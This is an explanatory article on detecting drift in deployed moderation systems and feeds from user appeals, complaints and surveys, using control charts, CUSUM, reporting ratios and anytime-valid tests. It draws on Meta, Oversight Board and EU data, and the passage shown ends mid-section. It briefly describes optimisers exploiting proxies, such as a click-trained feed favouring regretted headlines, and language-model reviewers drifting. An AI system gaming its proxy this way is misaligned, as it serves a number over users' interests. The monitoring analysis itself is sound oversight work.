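# User trust measures and complaint patterns as warnings that a deployed system is drifting from its purpose

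## What drift from a mission is, and which user signals might show it

Suppose a social media company runs a moderation system, a combination of software and human reviewers, to remove posts that break its rules and leave everything else alone. Over several months, the system also starts to remove health information, such as a patient's account of a medicine's side effects, because the posts name drugs and the rules forbid selling drugs. Managers see removals rising on the company's dashboard and take this as progress against drug dealers. The people who lost these posts know they weren't selling drugs, and some of them complain. For anyone who runs a moderation system, a recommendation feed or a chatbot, a practical question is whether such complaints, along with ratings and trust surveys, can reveal this kind of change early enough to correct it.

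In February 2026, an Instagram user posted a video about the prescription drugs she had taken for nausea in pregnancy and the fentanyl she received during labour. Meta, which owns Instagram, removed it under a rule against admitting to the use of high-risk drugs, and upheld the removal when she appealed. *Prescription drugs in pregnancy and childbirth* (2026), published by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, reports that Meta conceded the error only after the Board raised the case. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, has collected nearly 100 accounts of platforms removing or suppressing reproductive health content, and judged that almost none of the material broke the platforms' stated rules. Because EFF asked for such stories, its collection can establish that the error recurs, but not how often it happens or whether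 it has become more common, as a claim of drift would require.

A system's mission is its stated purpose, such as removing only what breaks the rules or showing people what they value. Companies can rarely measure a mission directly, so they rely on a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as clicks or thumbs-up. Value drift occurs when a system's behaviour gradually moves away from its mission. Information systems researchers use "drift" more loosely. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a paper on fairness audits of language models, uses a definition from that field, in which drift means the unexpected outcomes that arise as people design and use a system. Those outcomes may be welcome. Value drift, however, is a departure from a stated purpose, so when a company states its purpose vaguely, people can reasonably disagree about whether the system has drifted.

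### Four routes away from the mission

An update can change the system, often for the better. In its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), Meta attributes a fall in views of rule-breaking nudity on Facebook to its deployment of large language models. But an update can also drop something that nobody is monitoring. In 2018 Facebook moved its reviewers to a new system and failed to carry over a piece of internal guidance from 2017 that let users discuss the prison conditions of people on its list of dangerous individuals. According to the Oversight Board's *Öcalan's isolation* decision, the company noticed three years later, and only because a user appealed to the Board. Facebook said it could not work out how many posts it had removed in the meantime.

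A deployed system can drift even if its operator changes nothing. Many organisations rent a model from a provider, and *Auditing a Moving Target* distinguishes "version drift", where the provider changes how it delivers the same model, from "product drift", where it replaces or withdraws the model behind an unchanged name. An update may also move a problem to where nobody measures it. The same paper cites research by Mejia and Parker (2021) on ride-sharing platforms that had changed what drivers see of a request. Mejia and Parker no longer found the discrimination that earlier studies had documented at the request stage, but they did find it in cancellations after the driver had accepted.

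Users or the world can change while the system stays the same. On Facebook, violent and graphic content rose from about 0.15% of views at the end of 2025 to about 0.20% in the second quarter of 2026, which Meta attributes to real-world events. Such changes can be hard to spot in the data as a whole. *DriftGuard* (2026), which proposes a monitor for toxic-post detectors, notes that a detector can become more likely to miss harmful content even when the overall text shifts only modestly. For example, a new code word for an insult barely changes a month's worth of posts, but it may be enough to get the insult past the detector.

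An optimiser, meaning anything that pushes a number up, such as a learning algorithm or a team with a target, can exploit a proxy. A feed that learns from clicks will favour headlines that people regret clicking. Users also adapt to proxies. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Taxonomy of User Signals* (2025) gives the example of creators who urge followers to like a post because they expect the algorithm to reward it. Raters in Community Notes, the programme on X in which volunteers write and rate corrections to posts, may have adapted too. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) reports that after X introduced an incentive for raters, notes on controversial content became less likely than other notes to reach "Helpful" status. Raters may have been playing safe to protect their scores, though the timing alone does not prove it. Complaint counts are also proxies. A team that earns its bonus by reducing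 complaints can do so by improving the system or by making the complaint form harder to find.

Finally, the operator can quietly redefine the target. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a moderation system that keeps its policy in a library of past cases outside the model. Editing the library can add a category of violation, move the boundary of an existing one, or change the outcome for certain content, all without retraining. This is convenient for a company whose rules change often, but it also means that the record of model versions won't show when the target has changed.

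Unlike drift, a sudden fault starts at a moment engineers can date, and a repair returns the system to its earlier behaviour. Combs (2026), in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*, reported that Meta blamed technical glitches for removals that critics saw as suppression. Outsiders who have only the company's word may struggle to tell a fault from drift. The lost guidance on prison conditions has features of both, since the cause was a single slip but the damage built up over three years.

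An openly announced change of policy is not drift either, however unpopular. In January 2025 Meta announced steps "to allow for more speech", and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) claims a cut of more than 75% in weekly enforcement mistakes in the United States since that effort began. Removals for hateful content on Facebook fell to 3.4 million, the lowest since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. A user who complains about this is objecting to the new mission, but a raw count of complaints doesn't distinguish that objection from a report that the system has left its mission.

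### What users produce

"Complaint" here covers user reports, appeals, support tickets and public grievances. Ratings, survey answers and users leaving are also signals. The speeds below are approximate.

| Signal | What it directly measures | How fast it arrives | Who produces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User report, or flag | Someone's judgement that a post or output is wrong or harmful | Minutes to days | Anyone who sees the item, including people acting in bad faith |
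| Appeal | An affected person's request for review of a decision | Days to weeks, or months before an outside body | Mostly people whose content the platform removed or restricted |
| Support ticket | A problem in the user's own words | Hours to days | Users who find the form and bother to fill it in |
| Rating | Approval of one item at one moment | Seconds | Users who choose to rate |
| Survey answer | An opinion on the question the company asked | Weeks to months | People in the sample who agree to answer |
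| Leaving | The end of someone's use of the service | Weeks to months, and certain only in hindsight | Users who have an alternative, or have had enough |

Fast signals tend to be hard to interpret. The Knight-Georgetown Institute classes clicks, likes and upvotes as nearly effortless and ambiguous, and survey responses, user controls and long-term retention as clear. Treating retention as clear seems right for judging a feed over years, but a user's departure is a late warning and doesn't show why they left.

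Who can complain also depends on the direction of drift. When a moderation system starts removing too much, most of the evidence has to come from the people whose posts were removed, because readers can't report the removal of posts they never saw. When it removes too little, the evidence comes from viewers. A drop in user reports could therefore mean that the platform is cleaner or that the system is removing too much.

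Appeals also expose a mistake only if a reviewer recognises it. Several human reviewers had already assessed the pregnancy video when its author appealed, and the internal appeal failed too. In the Öcalan case, the guidance permitting the post had gone missing, so it is unsurprising that a second moderator confirmed the first one's mistake. Reviewers who work from drifted rules will reject the complaints that could expose the drift. The number of upheld complaints, meaning those a reviewer found to be right, will then stay low even as the system drifts. The outside route worked for the pregnancy video, but the decision came only on 29 October, about eight months after the post.

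### Precision, recall and prevalence

Suppose that in January users publish 100,000 posts, of which 1,000 break the rules. The system removes 900 posts, including 810 of the rule-breaking ones. Precision is the share of enforcement actions that were correct under the platform's own rules, here 810/900, or 90%. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system caught, here 810/1,000, or 81%. Prevalence is the share of all content views that go to rule-breaking content. If people viewed posts a million times that month and 2,000 of those views were of rule-breaking posts, prevalence was 0.2%. Meta's *Prevalence* explains that the measure counts views because one post may reach nobody and another may reach a million people.

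By July the system is also removing 300 harmless health posts a month, and nothing else has changed. Total removals have risen by a third, to 1,200, and wrongful removals have risen from 90 to 390. Precision has dropped to 67.5% (810/1,200), while recall is still 81% and prevalence is still about 0.2%. A manager who tracks removals would think the system had improved, while one who tracks prevalence would see no change. Prevalence doesn't measure over-removal, so a platform that deleted every post before anyone saw it would have a prevalence of zero, the best possible score.

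Counts of moderation actions are a poor sign of drift because they depend on both how much rule-breaking there was and how well the system handled it. Meta warns against reading them as a measure of effectiveness. In *Content actioned*, it gives the example of spammers sharing 10 million posts with the same malicious link. If Meta removes them all, the count spikes although detection has not improved. Davy describes a real case in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, a critique of the reporting rules in the European Union's Digital Services Act. In late 2024, Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled, to 66.6 million in a quarter. Users might have posted more of it, detection might have improved, or the system might have begun catching innocent posts. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number of successful appeals more than doubled.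 Davy concludes that wrongful removals rose at least somewhat, but that nobody can calculate precision from these figures because many people with a good case never appeal.

Meta's *Precision* describes measuring precision by sampling content that Meta acted on and having reviewers label each item as violating or not, sometimes with two reviewers and a third to break ties. Recall is harder to measure, since the sample has to come from posts the system left alone. In the example above, 190 of the 99,100 untouched posts break the rules, so a reviewer who checks 1,000 untouched posts will find about two violations.

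Meta began publishing global precision in 2025, and it reported about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram for the end of the first half of 2026. So about nine in every hundred actions on Facebook hit content that broke no rule. A global average can also hide a sharp drop in one category. If health posts make up 1% of removals and precision among them falls from 90% to 30%, the overall figure falls by only 0.6 of a percentage point.

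Precision doesn't help either when the operator has redefined the target, because reviewers label the sample under the current rules. If the company in the example rewrote its drug rule to cover any mention of a medicine, the 300 health posts would count as correct removals, and July's precision would be 1,110/1,200, or 92.5%, better than January's. The number of mistakes is also worth tracking alongside the rate. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes a steady rate of mistakes in the last quarter of 2025 but a rise of over 100% in the number of false positives, meaning acceptable posts that Meta removed.

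### An unsettled practice

Operators who want to monitor for drift have little agreed method to follow. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) set out to map the difficulties in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published it in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. They held three workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 federal experts, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 attendees. They also reviewed 87 papers, then sorted the workshop comments and the literature by theme. The report records expert opinion and does not test any monitoring method. It focuses on generative AI, so it applies to older moderation classifiers and feeds only by extension.

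Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories:

- functionality, or whether the system continues to work as intended
- operational, or whether service stays consistent across the infrastructure
- human factors, which covers transparency and quality for the people using the system
- security against attack and misuse
- compliance with laws and other rules
- large-scale impacts, or whether the system promotes human flourishing

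Within these categories, "gaps" are under-explored areas and "barriers" are known obstacles. Detecting drift is a barrier under functionality, partly because correct labels for a live system's outputs are often late, expensive or unavailable. Establishing baselines, the past levels used to judge new measurements, is a gap in the same category. Workshop participants also wanted agreed thresholds for when a deviation would trigger a review.

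Even a company that has a baseline may soon lose it. In 2024 Meta trained its labellers to recognise violent and graphic content more accurately, and the measured prevalence of that content on Facebook rose. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributes the rise to better labelling rather than to an increase in such content. Meta now plans to use AI tools in measuring prevalence, which could again make new figures hard to compare with earlier ones.

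Rao and colleagues place user feedback under human factors. They list research on feedback loops between people and AI systems as a gap, and the work of collecting feedback as a barrier. One workshop participant expected people to answer pop-up surveys only when they were unhappy. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature, which may mean that practitioners run into these problems more often than researchers study them. The use of complaints to detect drift does not clearly belong to any one category.

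In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism in which people affected by a system file reports, an administrator pools them over time, and certain patterns in the pool lead to action. They know of no such mechanism in mainstream use for AI systems. Public complaints sometimes serve the same purpose, as they did before OpenAI rolled back a GPT-4o update in April 2025, but Dai and colleagues point out that relying on them favours problems that make for popular posts. Complaints about a clinic losing a page of dosage advice, for example, are unlikely to spread widely.

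A participant in the NIST workshops asked what happens to the monitoring of drift when the loop between monitoring and intervention gets tighter. In content moderation, a tighter loop can resolve complaints without correcting the drift. If a company restores every health post whose author appeals but changes nothing else, it will satisfy everyone who complained and continue to remove health posts.

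## Theory: how a stream of complaints can become an alarm

To correct drift rather than individual decisions, a company has to examine complaints in bulk and decide when a change in them calls for an investigation. An alarm is a rule, set in advance, for making that decision. Before choosing one, the company needs to understand what affects the number of complaints it receives.

### Why complaints rise

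Some people complain because the system wronged them, and others complain although it treated them correctly. Reporting propensity is the probability that someone who meets a problem, or believes they have, complains about it. The expected number of complaints is then:

(people harmed × their reporting propensity) + (people not harmed × their reporting propensity)

Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts a week, each from a different user, and 2% of the removals are wrong. Users appeal 10% of the wrong removals and 1% of the correct ones. The error rate then rises to 3%.

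| | 2% wrong | 3% wrong | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly affected users | 20,000 | 30,000 | +50% |
| Their appeals | 2,000 | 3,000 | +50% |
| Rightly affected users | 980,000 | 970,000 | −1% |
| Their appeals | 9,800 | 9,700 | −1% |
| All appeals | 11,800 | 12,700 | +8% |

The system makes 50% more mistakes, but total appeals rise by only about 8%, because at the start five out of six appeals come from people whose posts broke the rules.

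Total appeals could also reach 12,700 without any loss of accuracy. The platform might remove 1,076,000 posts instead of a million. Users whose posts were rightly removed might appeal at a rate of 1.09% instead of 1%, perhaps because a popular creator urged followers to contest everything. Or users whose posts were wrongly removed might appeal at a rate of 14.5% instead of 10%, perhaps because they found the form easier to use.

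Counting upheld appeals helps to separate these explanations. If reviewers judge every appeal correctly, the count rises from 2,000 to 3,000 when the error rate rises, but stays at 2,000 when only unfounded appeals increase. It reaches about 2,150 when the platform removes more posts, and the company can allow for this by dividing by the number of removals. But if wronged users become more willing to appeal, the count reaches 2,900, which the company could easily mistake for a less accurate system. The company could also miss a real rise in errors. If the error rate rises to 3% while wronged users lose faith in appeals and their propensity to appeal falls from 10% to 6.7%, upheld appeals stay at about 2,000. A random audit, in which experts review a random sample of decisions regardless of who complained, would show whether the error rate had changed.

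Real reviewers make mistakes, which weakens the signal. If they uphold 90% of valid appeals and 5% of invalid ones, the number of upheld appeals rises from 2,290 to 3,185, an increase of 39% instead of 50%. Reviewers who drift along with the system can erase the signal. If they start perfect but come to recognise only two thirds of valid appeals, they will uphold 2,000 appeals both before and after the error rate rises.

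Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes a check for this problem when the reviewer is a language model. Before monitoring begins, people label a fixed set of items. The reviewer then re-scores one of these "anchors" at regular intervals. Since the items and the human labels never change, a lasting shift in the scores suggests that the reviewer has changed. Li tested this on simulated streams in which a stricter scoring prompt made the reviewer harsher. The method correctly attributed the change to the reviewer in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset and in every run on another. But it needs enough anchors. In a related test with a quarter as many anchors, re-scored a quarter as often, it usually attributed the change to the product.

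A moderation company could do the same with human reviewers by slipping old, settled cases into their queues. It would have to replace those cases whenever it changed its rules, or the reviewers would appear to drift when they were only following the new policy.

### Ordinary noise and control charts

If users decided independently whether to appeal, a rise of 900 would be easy to spot, because a count of 11,800 would have a standard deviation (its typical distance from the average) of only about 109, the square root of 11,800. But complaint volumes usually vary much more, because many people react to the same events. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) counted an average of 125 posts a day over three years on a Reddit forum about OpenAI's chatbot, but 700 a day in the week after OpenAI released GPT-5.

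If the platform's weekly appeals have a standard deviation of 10%, or 1,180, the extra 900 appeals are only about three quarters of a standard deviation above average, and more than one ordinary week in five would be at least that high. If upheld appeals also vary by 10%, their standard deviation is 200, so the extra 1,000 is five standard deviations above average, which almost never happens by chance.

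A control chart turns this reasoning into an alarm. Walter Shewhart invented it at Bell Labs in the 1920s for manufacturing. The company calculates the signal's average and standard deviation over a period when the system was working acceptably. It draws a line at the average and limits three standard deviations above and below, then plots each new week and investigates any point outside the limits. For total appeals, the limits are 8,260 and 15,340, and 12,700 is well within them. For upheld appeals, the limits are 1,400 and 2,600, so 3,000 triggers an alarm in the first week.

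The chart can only show a departure from the baseline period. If the system had already drifted by then, the company will treat a bad level of error as normal, so it should check the baseline with a random audit. It also has to choose the right measure. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) notes that detection is fast when the measure matches the direction of the later shift, but that a poor match may leave little or no power to detect it. Upheld appeals can reveal over-removal but not under-removal, so a company worried about both needs a second chart, perhaps of upheld user reports.

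### Adding up small excesses

A control chart of this kind judges each week separately, so a small but persistent rise can stay inside the limits for a long time. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954, adds the weeks together. To detect an increase:

1. Express each new observation as a number of standard deviations above the baseline average.
2. Subtract an allowance, k, usually half the size of the shift the company wants to catch. For a shift of one standard deviation, k is 0.5.
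3. Add the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, set it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold, h, often 5.

The new total is max(0, old total + observation − k). The allowance k pulls the total back towards zero when nothing has changed, and stopping the total from falling below zero prevents a long run of good weeks from offsetting a later problem. A second running total, with the signs reversed, detects decreases.

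A textbook chapter, *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, works through an example with a baseline average of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. The true average rises by about 6.5 after the seventh observation. The table shows the calculation from that point, with k = 0.5 and h = 5.

| Observation | Value | Standard deviations above 50 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 52.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
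| 8 | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 5.91 |

At observation 8, for example, the total is 0.14 + 1.95 − 0.5 = 1.59. The alarm comes at observation 12, the fifth after the change. The ordinary control chart raises no alarm because none of the values reaches its upper limit of 65.

### False alarms against delay

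Statisticians compare alarms by their average run length, the average number of observations before the alarm sounds. When nothing has changed, a long run is good, because every alarm is false. When something has changed, a long run means delay. The same chapter gives these figures for the two charts:

| True shift, in standard deviations | Control chart | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 |
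| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

With weekly data, the CUSUM gives a false alarm about once in nine years and takes about ten weeks to detect a shift of one standard deviation. The control chart takes about 44 weeks to detect the same shift but is slightly faster for very large ones, so some manufacturers run both. The CUSUM would take between 10 and 38 weeks to detect the rise in total appeals, which is about three quarters of a standard deviation. With upheld appeals, either chart would take a week or two. Tracking upheld appeals instead of total appeals would therefore save more time here than switching to a better chart.

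A lower threshold shortens the delay but causes more false alarms. The right threshold depends on how much harm a delay does and how much work a false alarm creates. In the appeals example, each week of delay means another 10,000 wrongful removals. If responding to an alarm only means having experts check a sample of 1,000 posts, the company should accept false alarms far more often than once in nine years. But staff who have chased many false alarms may stop taking them seriously. Running more charts also produces more false alarms, so a company with a separate CUSUM for each of 100 complaint categories should expect one about every five weeks.

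Engineers sometimes make a CUSUM more sensitive just after a repair by starting the running total at half the threshold instead of zero. This cuts the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 observations to 6.35, while the average time to a false alarm falls only from 465 to 430. This head start would suit a company that has just corrected a classifier and wants to know quickly if the correction failed.

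All these figures assume that the company knows the true baseline and that one observation doesn't affect the next. Complaint data often break the second assumption, because a news story can raise complaints for several weeks. False alarms will then be more frequent than the table shows, so a company should test its rule on past data before relying on it.

### When the same rise takes a year

In the example so far, the error rate jumped from 2% to 3% at once, but drift is usually slower. Suppose the same rise takes 50 weeks, so that upheld appeals climb by 20 a week, from 2,000 to 3,000.

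Many dashboards compare the latest week with the average of the previous four. That average is, in effect, two and a half weeks old, so it lags the current figure by 50 upheld appeals, an apparent excess of about 2.5% at the start and 1.7% by the end. With a standard deviation of 200, an excess of 50 is too small to notice in any one week. A CUSUM of these differences wouldn't help, because 50 is a quarter of a standard deviation and the allowance is half of one, so the running total would keep falling back to zero. The error rate could rise by half without the dashboard showing anything unusual.

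A fixed baseline shows the full increase. Ignoring random noise, upheld appeals pass the control chart's upper limit of 2,600 just after week 30. A CUSUM with the same settings as before raises an alarm in week 15, when upheld appeals have reached 2,300 and the error rate is 2.3%. Its running total grows slowly at first, then faster as the weekly excess increases. *CUSUM Control Charts*, the documentation for the statistics program JMP, recommends the method for this kind of gradual drift.

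Dai, Garcia and colleagues used a fixed baseline to monitor topics on the ChatGPT forum. For each topic, their test compares new posts with the average level up to the day tracking began, multiplied by a tolerance. Posts about emotional attachment to the chatbot began rising steadily soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the test could have detected the rise by October. The analysis was retrospective, but the test used only the data that would have been available at each date. Their procedure also lets analysts restart the tests whenever a new model comes out. Restarting makes sense if a release changes what people talk about, but a company that did so every few weeks would in effect be using a rolling baseline.

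A fixed baseline eventually goes out of date, for example when the platform grows or the company redesigns its appeal form. If the platform grows, upheld appeals per removal are a better measure than the raw count. The company should audit the system before setting a new baseline. Otherwise, a company that resets its chart in week 50 will treat a 3% error rate as normal.

### Comparing categories of complaint

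A total count of complaints, like a global precision figure, can hide drift in a single category. In Li's simulations, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild loss of quality in one topic, but a monitor that tracked each topic separately could detect it with the same amount of expensive review.

Drug regulators have long received reports of side effects without knowing how many patients didn't report theirs, so they look at the mix of reports instead of the number. The same method works for complaints. Suppose a platform receives 4,000 complaints from people who post in Portuguese, including 120 (3%) about removed health posts. Everyone else sends 60,000 complaints, including 600 (1%) about removed health posts.

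| | Removed health posts | Other complaints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese-language users | 120 | 3,880 | 4,000 |
| Everyone else | 600 | 59,400 | 60,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio is the first group's share divided by the second's. Here the shares are 3% (120/4,000) and 1% (600/60,000), so the ratio is 3. Health posts are three times as common in the Portuguese complaints, perhaps because the Portuguese classifier has begun to confuse medical advice with drug sales.

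A common alarm rule requires at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. *Safety Evaluation of the Combination with Dexrazoxane and Anthracyclines*, a study of cancer drugs, attributes these conditions to the UK's medicines regulator. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from those expected if language made no difference, and here it is about 135. The minimum of three reports guards against ratios based on only one or two people.

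If a new complaint form makes everyone twice as likely to complain, all four cells of the table double and the ratio stays at 3. But the ratio doesn't measure harm. *Drug spectrum and disproportionality signals for diabetes insipidus in FAERS*, which uses a closely related ratio, treats a high value as disproportionate reporting and not as evidence of cause or clinical risk. Portuguese speakers may just write about health more often. A rise from 1 to 3 might be a sign of drift, but a ratio that has been 3 for years is not. The ratio also wouldn't reveal a fault that tripled the share of health complaints in both groups.

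A surge in one category of complaints can also hide a surge in another. Suppose a login failure prompts 8,000 extra complaints from Portuguese-language users. The 120 health complaints are now 1% of 12,000, so the ratio falls from 3 to 1, even though the platform is removing just as many health posts as before. A surge in the comparison group can have the same effect. If Spanish-language users send 1,200 new complaints about removed health posts, the share outside Portuguese rises to 1,800 of 61,200, or 2.9%, and the ratio again falls to about 1. The alarm for Portuguese then stops because the problem has spread to Spanish.

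Drug-safety researchers call this masking. *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* repeated its analysis with a much broader comparison pool because one drug supplied 51.3% of the original pool and could have hidden some signals. It notes that important masking is uncommon in large drug databases and mainly affects rarely reported events. Masking may be a bigger problem for platforms, since their complaints come in sharper waves. In the week after the GPT-5 release, 27% of all posts on the ChatGPT forum contained at least one of three complaints about the new model.

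The usual remedy is to remove the dominant category and recalculate. *The Possible Role of Prescribing Medications, Including Central Nervous System Drugs*, a study of reports of male infertility, found that some ratios rose afterward while others were not statistically significant. A company can also chart health complaints per removed post, since a wave of login complaints does not lower that figure.

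### Checking after every complaint

Comparing many categories many times makes false alarms likely. A conventional test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm when run once, at a time chosen beforehand. Over a year of independent weekly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to 93%. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that any such test, repeated on an endless stream of data, will eventually raise an alarm even if the system never changes.

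Li tested a common practice: comparing recent scores with the baseline after every new observation, using a conventional test at the 5% level. On simulated streams with no drift, this raised false alarms in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on another. An "anytime-valid" test, designed for continuous checking, did so in 3%. Such a test limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however often someone checks. A CUSUM gives a weaker guarantee, since it only keeps false alarms far apart on average.

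The stronger guarantee can slow detection. Farran's anytime-valid monitor took substantially longer than its rivals to detect drift that affected only part of the data. Li's experiments showed no such penalty. The anytime-valid test caught a subtle change in the reviewer model in 97% of runs on one dataset and 83% on the other. A close relative of the CUSUM, which Li had calibrated on drift-free data, caught the change in only 8% and 40% of runs, though it kept false alarms to 8% and 3%. However, Li designed the anytime-valid test, and a company would need to repeat the comparison on its own complaints.

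### Finding the group a system harms

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, apply an anytime-valid test directly to complaints. They imagine a database where people report bad experiences with one system, such as a lender's loan algorithm. The aim is to find groups of people whom the system harms more often than others. Dai, Raji and colleagues later broadened the idea of such a database into aggregated individual reporting.

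The test needs to know each group's share of the reference population, meaning everyone the system could have affected. For each group there are two hypotheses:

- Null hypothesis: the group's share of reports is no more than β times its share of the population.
- Alternative: the group's share of reports is more than β times its share of the population.

The administrator chooses β, the degree of over-representation that matters. If a group makes up 5% of users and β is 1.5, the test checks for evidence that more than 7.5% of reports come from that group.

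One version of the test works like a series of bets against the null hypothesis. It starts with a notional stake of 1, which grows with each report from the group and shrinks with each report from anyone else. With the largest bet the method allows, a report from the group in this example multiplies the stake by 1.925, and any other report multiplies it by 0.925. If exactly 7.5% of reports come from the group, the expected stake stays at 1. If 15% do, the stake typically grows by about 3% per report. The real test adjusts the size of each bet using only past reports.

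Ville's inequality makes continuous checking safe. A gambler who starts with £1, plays only fair or unfavourable games and never goes into debt has at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching £10, no matter when they decide to stop. In the same way, if the null hypothesis is true, the stake has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10. An administrator can therefore check the stake after every report and raise an alarm the first time it reaches 10.

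Testing many groups requires a higher threshold. Dai and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error probability by the number of groups. With 29 groups and an overall limit of 10%, the stake has to reach 290. In the example above, that takes about 180 reports instead of about 70. The delay grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, so doubling the number to 58 would add only about 20 reports.

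This shows only that a group is over-represented among reports. Concluding that the system harms its members more often requires an assumption about how readily they complain. Dai and colleagues use the ratio of reports to harmful events, both for the group and for the whole population. If the group's ratio is at most b times the population's, then its relative risk, meaning its rate of harm divided by the average rate, is at least β/b. With β = 1.75 and b = 1.25, the group suffers harm at least 1.4 times as often as average. If b could be as high as 2, the same alarm shows only that the relative risk is at least 0.875, so the group could be better off than average.

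They also derive a version that separates true reports from false ones, as the complaint equation does. In the appeals example, its result depends heavily on the assumption. Suppose a group is over-represented by half among appeals in a week when 2% of all removals are wrong. If its members have the same propensities to appeal as everyone else, 8.6% of the removals they experience must be wrong. But the same over-representation would arise with an error rate of 2% if members whose removals were correct appealed 1.6% of the time instead of 1%. The company can't tell from the reports alone whether it has a serious failure or a harmless difference in how often people appeal.

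### Vaccines and mortgages

Dai and colleagues first tried the method on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Researchers already knew that young men faced a higher risk, so the team tested how soon the reports could have revealed it. The team divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and replayed the US government's reports from 2021 in order. With β = 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March. It flagged boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May, around the time regulators authorised the vaccine for the younger members of that group. Raising β to 3 delayed the first alarm only until 5 April.

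These results are encouraging, but the researchers knew in advance which side effect to examine. They suggest that case studies published in early 2021 could have led an administrator to examine the same one. A platform would likewise need some reason to single out a category of complaint, or it would have to test many categories and require stronger evidence for each.

The second experiment used data on US mortgage applications from 2019, when lenders refused some racial groups more often than others with similar finances. Dai and colleagues took about 183,000 refused applicants at three large lenders and divided them into 115 groups by race, sex and age. They counted a refusal as harmful if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio. No complaint database existed, so they simulated three patterns of reporting. In the most helpful pattern, 90% of applicants with healthy finances reported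 their refusal, but only 10% of those in the worst financial position did. In the least helpful, these figures were reversed. The table gives averages for the betting test over 100 random orderings of the reports.

| Who reports | Reports before first alarm, β = 1.2 | True relative risk of flagged group | Reports before first alarm, β = 1.8 | True relative risk of flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
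| Mostly applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Every refused applicant | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly applicants with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The groups the test flagged did suffer more harm than average, even when most reports came from people without a valid grievance. But the least reliable reporters produced the fastest alarms, so a fast alarm does not by itself indicate a serious problem. Raising β, the over-representation required for an alarm, from 1.2 to 1.8 multiplied the number of reports needed by 11 to 26, and in the most helpful pattern one of the 100 runs had still raised no alarm after 40,000 reports.

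A faster test, whose error guarantee is only approximate, did worse in one case. With β = 1.6 and the least helpful reporters, it raised its first alarm after an average of 271 reports, and the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of 1.05. An administrator who acted on that alarm would have investigated discrimination against people whom lenders had treated almost the same as everyone else.

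The method can also miss drift because it compares a group with the rest of the population at the same time. If a system became worse for everyone equally, each group's share of reports would stay the same. But the groups don't have to be demographic. Dai and colleagues give the example of testing whether one batch of a medicine is faulty, and a platform could compare users served by different versions of its classifier. It could also track change over time by comparing a group's share of complaints with its past share instead of its share of the population. Dai and colleagues accept that their algorithms could use historical baselines, but warn that their conclusions about harm wouldn't apply without a new analysis of how people report.

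## Records of deployed moderation systems: appeals, reversals and error rates

Platforms that operate in the European Union publish how many moderation decisions their users appeal and how many of those they reverse, so outsiders can use real data for calculations about complaints. The published figures seem contradictory at first, because the share of decisions that platforms get wrong is about 9%, 30% or 59%, depending on the source.

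The lowest figure is based on the worldwide precision Meta reported for the end of the first half of 2026, about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. The 30% comes from the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), which counts only decisions that users appealed to the platform itself. Platforms reversed almost 50 million of 165 million such decisions over two years.

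The 59% comes from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* for April 2025 to March 2026. The centre is a non-profit, independent of the platforms, and people and organisations in the EU can bring disputes to it for free. Its staff saw the content in 2,907 cases and disagreed with the platform in 1,714 of them.

### Why all three can be right

The first two figures are consistent if users appeal wrong actions more often than correct ones. Suppose a platform takes 1,000 actions, of which 90 are wrong. If users appeal 20% of the wrong actions and 5% of the correct ones, the platform receives 18 valid appeals and about 46 invalid ones. Reviewers who judge every appeal correctly will reverse 28% of the appealed actions, although only 9% of all actions were wrong.

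The general rule is easiest to write in odds, the number of cases of one kind for each case of the other:

odds that an appeal succeeds = odds that an action was wrong × (propensity of wronged users ÷ propensity of others)

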